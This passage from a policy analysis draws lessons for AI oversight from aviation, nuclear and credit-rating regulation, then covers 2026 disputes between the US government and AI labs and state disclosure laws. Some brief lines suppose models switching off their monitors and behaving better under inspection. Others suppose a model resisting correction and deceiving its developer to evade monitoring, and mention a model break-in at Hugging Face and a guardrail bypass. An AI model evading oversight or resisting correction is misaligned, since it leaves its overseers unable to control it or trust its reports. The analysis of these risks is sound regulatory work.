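The regulator can still use the game for precautions, because a lab runs safety tests, files reports and repairs its monitoring many times before any disaster, and officials can reward or punish it each time. For firms that no penalty will deter, Ayres and Braithwaite put measures that make the offence impossible, such as taking away a licence, at the top of their pyramid. Escalating step by step is too slow once a model is dangerous, so officials would have to be able to use those measures immediately.

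## What aviation, nuclear power and finance show about close regulation

Regulators in other industries have long relied on insiders to find problems. This has worked fairly well when pilots report their own mistakes and when nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. It failed when Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and when credit-rating agencies graded mortgage securities for the banks that sold them.

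### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

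The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following April. Pilots had a reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in August the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the system.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how aviation workers report safety problems to NASA. A pilot, mechanic, controller or flight attendant sends a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, who include retired pilots and controllers, can contact the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes what it learns.

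The FAA promises not to use these reports as evidence. If it finds out about a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence as long as:

- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA had not caught the person breaking its rules in the previous five years;
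- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no anonymity. NASA passes them to the authorities with the name attached.

By 2017 NASA had received more than 1.48 million reports, including almost 92,000 in 2016, and had issued over 6,350 alerts. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The evidence that the system prevents crashes is weaker. Its director told NBAA (2012), a business-aviation association, that the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. But airlines also got better engines, simulators and collision warnings over the same decades, and nobody has separated the effects. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety, because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots become more willing to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation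 Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistic based on these counts.

AI companies have near misses too, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would make them report these to the government. A neutral body could also take reports from individual employees, though it would struggle to keep those employees anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of plane, so NASA can hide who made a mistake by removing a few details. But if only thirty people know that an unreleased model switched off its monitor, removing the name of the person who reported it doesn't hide much. The FAA's promise also covers only accidental violations, but an AI regulator would often want to hear about deliberate decisions, such as a manager's choice to keep using that model.

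### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran America's other reactors feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

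The law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. In 2021 each operator could have owed more than $130 million per reactor.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO. A team visits each plant about every two years. Teams for the larger reviews have historically had 18 to 25 members, some from other utilities. Each team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and training, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. It presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person.

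Rees described a yearly meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's latest grades. Between visits, a utility's head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry on INPO's data platform, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also gives its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, so a bad grade can raise a plant's premium. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

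INPO's budget of about $110 million comes mainly from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a company has. As with FINRA, a company that dislikes its inspectors can't hire others. If a company ignores INPO, INPO can complain to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership.

The public doesn't see the grades. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use its reports against them. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the plant doesn't report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

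Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to tough private reviews and the involvement of top executives, rather than to federal authority. The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, suggests that federal authority mattered too. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the plant's management for years and little changed. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives left.

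The American chemical industry tried a similar programme, Responsible Care, without serious sanctions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said that an INPO for oil companies would have to come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

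Nuclear plants certainly run better than they did. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. INPO now puts the median plant above 93 per cent on a closely related measure. But there are several other explanations:

- The NRC rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island.
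- Operators gained experience and learned to refuel less often.
- Owners closed some of the worst plants, which raised the average.
- In the late 1990s utilities began selling reactors to specialist companies. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked these sales and the mergers that followed to a rise of about 10 per cent in operating performance.

Most of the rise in output came in INPO's second decade, which makes it hard to credit INPO with most of it. The fall in emergency shutdowns, from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990, is better evidence. But the NRC's new rules took effect over the same period, and every plant had joined INPO, so there was no comparison group.

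INPO and the NRC can also both miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had suspected cracks in plants of this type but let Davis-Besse run past the deadline it had set for inspections. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense.

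The blogger Devanney has the opposite complaint, that INPO ignores cost and has become obsessed with paperwork. This is one person's opinion, but nuclear companies do have an incentive to ignore each other's costs, because an accident at one would badly hurt the others, while safety rules that made its electricity expensive would do them little harm.

### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

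The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing picks some of its own employees to certify designs on the FAA's behalf and pays their salaries. In 2021, an FAA office of 47 people oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*), or about 32 for each person in the office.

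The 737 MAX was an update of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification work by 2016, including the plans that covered MCAS, as Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several things that Boeing knew and the FAA apparently did not:

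- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate went along with this.
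- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General supports the central point of the House report on the 737 MAX, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The auditors found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which suggests that following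 the same rules more strictly would not have prevented the crashes.

More information would not have been enough either. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

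Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) made several changes:

- The FAA can't delegate work on critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react, according to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office.
- The FAA approves the manufacturer's delegates and can remove them.
- Manufacturers have to give employees a confidential way to report hazards, and send the FAA a summary at least twice a year.
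- Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to hire and keep technical staff.
- An expert panel could enter manufacturers' premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. The FAA could then suspend a company's delegated powers.

The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days but took about two years to name its members. They reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently. The month before, a door plug had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold the plug in place. That was a failure of manufacturing rather than design, but it shows that the reforms had not fixed Boeing's safety problems.

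According to the inspector general, a recommendation to update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft is still unfinished. AI has the same problem, because a lab could present a much more capable model as a minor update to one that evaluators have already approved, the way Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system.

### Ratings paid for by the seller

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is usually the best grade. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the companies whose debt they rated. By the 2000s banks were bundling home loans into securities and needed AAA ratings to sell most of them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the most generous. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, earned $199 million from rating such products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006.

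The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its AAA rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

Economists have good evidence that credit ratings are affected by who pays for them. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's began charging companies in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared bonds rated by both agencies. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it alone charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 complex debt products and found that a leading agency often gave higher ratings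 than its own model implied. The products whose ratings most exceeded the model's later suffered worse downgrades.

The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, which was a common mistake and perhaps an honest one. Their ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better, although issuers paid for those too. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, while a few large banks brought in much of the mortgage business, so losing one of those banks meant losing substantial revenue. An evaluator of frontier AI would have even fewer clients.

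A 2006 law let the SEC register and inspect rating agencies but forbade it to regulate their methods. The agencies also had some protection from lawsuits, because courts often treated ratings as opinions. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to the securities they would rate. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose who rates their securities.

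Trahan's revised bill would adopt the measure that Congress dropped in 2010 by having the government assign evaluators. Even the July text gives officials more power over evaluators than the SEC had over rating agencies, because the Under Secretary approves evaluators' methods and can withdraw their licences.

### Why some inspectors were tougher than others

| | Cost to rivals of one firm's failure | Outside enforcer | Who pays for the checking | Regulator's own expertise |
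|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | Some, if passengers stop flying | FAA | FAA | Strong; NASA's analysts know the work |
| INPO | Very high | NRC, which can close a plant | All plants, through compulsory dues | Strong; the NRC has its own inspectors |
| Boeing | Low; Airbus can gain customers | FAA, which acted late | Boeing | Real, but badly outnumbered |
| Rating agencies | Low for each deal; high in a crash | SEC, with limited powers | The bank selling the security | Weak |

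Industry funding did not stop INPO from being tough, probably because no plant could take its money to another evaluator. By contrast, Boeing could influence its delegates' careers, and a bank could hire another rating agency. In both failures, the regulator also could not redo the work it had delegated, either because it lacked staff or because the law didn't let it judge the methods. Four cases are too few to prove which weakness mattered more, but an AI regime could avoid both by collecting fees from all the labs and employing enough experts to repeat some of the evaluators' tests.

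Giving labs a common interest in safety would be harder. They would all suffer if a disaster at one led Congress to shut down the industry, but a smaller accident might send that lab's customers to its rivals. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so a utility lost no business by helping another fix its reactor. INPO has kept working since some utilities began to compete, but none of them hopes to end the competition permanently by winning it, as a lab might.

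Congress could create a common interest by making every lab help pay for a catastrophe caused by one of them. With only five or six contributors, each would have a strong reason to inspect the others. They would also share a reason to keep an accident quiet, so they would need a duty to report violations to the government, like that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The NRC that closed Peach Bottom was also an independent agency, which a new AI regulator probably could not be after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

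### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors would have less to check an AI lab against than they have in nuclear power or aviation, because nobody knows yet which safety techniques will work for AI systems far more capable than today's. Physicists in 1979 knew how a reactor core melts, so INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, could write standards that made this less likely. A Boeing pilot using a simulator found the danger in MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, years before the first crash. Some AI models also apparently behave better when they notice they are being inspected, which reactors don't do.

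Nuclear power and aviation also change slowly. A reactor can run for decades, so a visit every two years is often enough, but a lab may replace its best model several times in two years. Congress, the FAA and the expert panel took more than three years to get from the 2020 law to a report on Boeing, and the planes they were discussing were still in service.

Most of the safeguards described here, including NASA's reporting system, INPO and the 2020 law, came after disasters that society survived and investigators could study. An AI regulator may not get the chance to learn from a disaster in this way.

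Near-miss reporting is the easiest of these practices to copy, since it can work before anyone is hurt. But it depends on small failures giving warning of large ones, as the United flight's near miss did for the TWA crash. A model that behaved well until it could resist correction might give no such warning.

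## How conflict between governments and AI companies affects cooperation

Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA has made promises about how it will treat pilots who do. AI companies had no comparable promise from the US government in 2026. In the first half of the year, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back another.

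Free-market writers tend to blame these conflicts on regulation, while the labs blame the lack of clear rules. Each explanation fits some of the disputes. In June, officials and labs had no agreed procedure to follow. In California in 2024, companies fought a safety bill because of the rules it proposed. The Pentagon and Anthropic wanted different things, and a safety law would probably not have settled their dispute.

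### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

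That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also made a nearly opposite threat, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

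The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. In the memo justifying it, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic as hostile. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and told him "we are very close here".

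Michael had a real concern about reliability. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission to make exceptions to its limits, and a commander can't wait for permission during an attack. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). An early critique in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raised concerns about reliability.

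Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That argument is hard to rebut because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered one of them, a procurement law that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging military systems, and ruled for Anthropic on August 27.

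By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic had also shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust the company, and Michael's memo had linked that distrust to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a proper hearing and misused the law. She added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

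A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which dates from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change an installed model, but the Pentagon will need newer ones, and Anthropic decides during training how those will behave.

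The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic had received no advance notice, but the judges called any error harmless because the company had since made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

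Both courts could be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ. They disagreed more directly about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the appeals court. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Lin's explanation better fits Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors using Claude for work unrelated to the military, which a need for unrestricted software doesn't explain.

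Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling also remained in effect after the appeals decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

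### The June interventions

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had just released. The rule applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

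Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The trigger was reportedly a way to bypass the models' safety guardrails that could help users find unknown software flaws and write code to attack them (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

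A senior official said the government imposed export controls because of Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to a problem officials had found, and that the company's unwillingness to address their concerns had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic thought the order was excessive for the problem.

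On June 26, the department let about 100 companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, for cybersecurity and science policy, asked it to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had not planned any such limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*. On June 26, OpenAI announced Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, for only a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026)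 reported that the government had to approve each customer first.

Trump administration officials wanted time for American intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). They approved a wider launch in early July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

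The Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal adds that OpenAI made "significant changes" at the government's request before releasing Sol, but doesn't describe them. The restriction on customers is much better documented than any change to the model.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | Required an export licence | Asked for a limited launch |
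| When | After release | Before release |
| What they feared | Use by foreign military intelligence | Use by criminals and hostile governments |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | About two weeks |
| What ended it | New safeguards | Government approval |

A third lab could have learned little from these cases about how officials would treat its next model. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* points out that the voluntary framework in Trump's order did not exist yet. The White House had published no criteria for approving Sol's customers. The government had not published its directive to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global,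 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both complained, but neither said the government should stay out of releases altogether. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default" (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

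In the officials' defence, they believed that a model already on sale had a dangerous flaw, and Congress had passed no law designed for that situation. Export controls were at least quick. A law like the FRONTIER Act would have let them act just as fast, but required them to give reasons and defend them at a hearing.

### How companies fight regulation

Companies cause conflict too. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks.

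Fifteen months earlier, Altman had suggested to the Senate that a federal agency license the most powerful models. A company can consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones. But Congress was nowhere near passing a federal law of that kind, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only American rules likely to bind it soon.

Anthropic asked for amendments instead. It objected to creating a new state agency and to letting the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

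Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Several Democrats in Congress had urged him to veto it, while more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had asked him to sign it. It is hard to tell how much the companies' lobbying influenced his decision.

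Before the 2026 US elections, people and companies in the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national standard instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

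Voters may not have known that AI was the issue, because ads against Bores attacked his time at the software company Palantir and its work for immigration authorities. A defeat for a candidate like him would therefore be weak evidence of what the public thinks of AI laws, but it could still convince other legislators that writing one is politically risky. Both sides' spending also means that any new AI regulator would answer to a Congress whose members had benefited from the labs' money or campaigned against it.

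In 2025 OpenAI also used a lawsuit to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Elon Musk had brought the suit over the company's conversion into a more conventional business. One of the non-profits was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 1047 and for the disclosure law that followed it. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the disclosure law, including those with legislators.

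Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Musk was involved because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. The brief is a good reason to ask about funding, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a California safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

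Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups like Encode to take part in talks between regulators and firms. Taking part would be harder for a group with a handful of staff if criticising a lab led to legal bills.

### What changed afterwards

The delays are the clearest effect. Anthropic's customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks, and most of OpenAI's customers waited about as long for Sol. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

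Anthropic also lost business because of the blacklist. According to Lin's ruling, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but that forecast was never fully tested because Lin suspended the government's measures in March.

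There is little evidence that labs shared less with officials. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic told several agencies about Mythos before making it available outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency had begun using it. In July, OpenAI said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to DW. Both companies signed the White House accord on September 29, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal.

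However, these are the dealings that companies chose to make public. If a lab had quietly stopped mentioning its worst test results, outsiders probably would not know.

The effect on speech is just as uncertain. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's measures threatened open debate about AI's dangers, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Those were predictions, and Anthropic kept publicly arguing for regulation. A smaller company that depended on one Pentagon contract might well have kept quiet.

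The conflict did not clearly change what the labs wanted from the law. OpenAI published its proposal for federal rules on June 2, more than three weeks before the White House asked it to limit Sol, and Anthropic had supported regulation for years. The Treasury's plan for a standing regulator was partly a response to the labs' complaints about what happened in June. The wording of the narrow emergency power in Anthropic's October draft bill came from California's existing laws, although a company might well ask for such a narrow power after an experience like the one in June.

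### Broken trust or healthy distance

The argument that conflict destroys trust rests mainly on what labs may learn from the Pentagon case. In January, Amodei wrote to officials about Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes" to explain why Anthropic wanted limits, and six weeks later the company was on a blacklist. Another lab might decide to disclose less about its models' failures, or to sell the models without limits and leave buyers to discover the failures themselves.

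The appeals court's reasoning adds to the problem by treating a lab's ability to change how its next model behaves as a security risk, whatever the lab's motive. A safety regulator needs labs to have that ability, because without it they couldn't comply with a corrective order.

On the other hand, a captured regulator would be unlikely to make two of the industry's most powerful companies hold back their best products. Officials identified a flaw in Anthropic's models, the company added safeguards, and the restrictions ended within three weeks. This sequence resembles Scholz's tit-for-tat strategy. Firms usually find enforcement excessive, so the labs' complaints are weak evidence that officials went too far. Officials would have a stronger case if they had published the standard they applied.

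In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, the Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions. It identified no safety failing for Anthropic to fix, so the dispute is not evidence of a regulator's independence. A government can also be hostile to one company while helping its competitors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Labs have some reason to fear that a dispute with one department will affect how another treats them, since Hegseth and Lutnick both answer to Trump. If the June export controls had been retaliation for the February dispute with the Pentagon, cooperating with any safety review would look dangerous to a company that had clashed with the government over something else. But two weeks later the White House also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon. This suggests that officials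 were worried about what the models could do.

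## Whether disclosure laws lead to stronger rules or block them

In September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a much weaker bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "very light-touch". SB 53 mainly makes labs disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk.

Supporters of disclosure laws expect them to lead to stronger rules, as officials learn about AI and labs get used to dealing with government. Critics expect politicians to pass a disclosure law, treat the problem as solved and then cite the law as a reason to reject tougher rules.

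### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside testing, security and internal deployment, and follow it;
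- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment.

The law sets no minimum level of safety. A lab has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a framework with weak commitments can comply. But the state attorney general can sue a large lab that breaks its commitments.

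Developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

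The law protects safety staff who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

### New York, Illinois and California's verifiers

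New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly, is weaker than the version legislators passed in June 2025. That version forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite dropped the ban. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

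The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies much of SB 53's wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, still differs from it in several ways:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee the law, and the large labs will pay its costs.
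- A large lab has to file a statement of its owners and contact details before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

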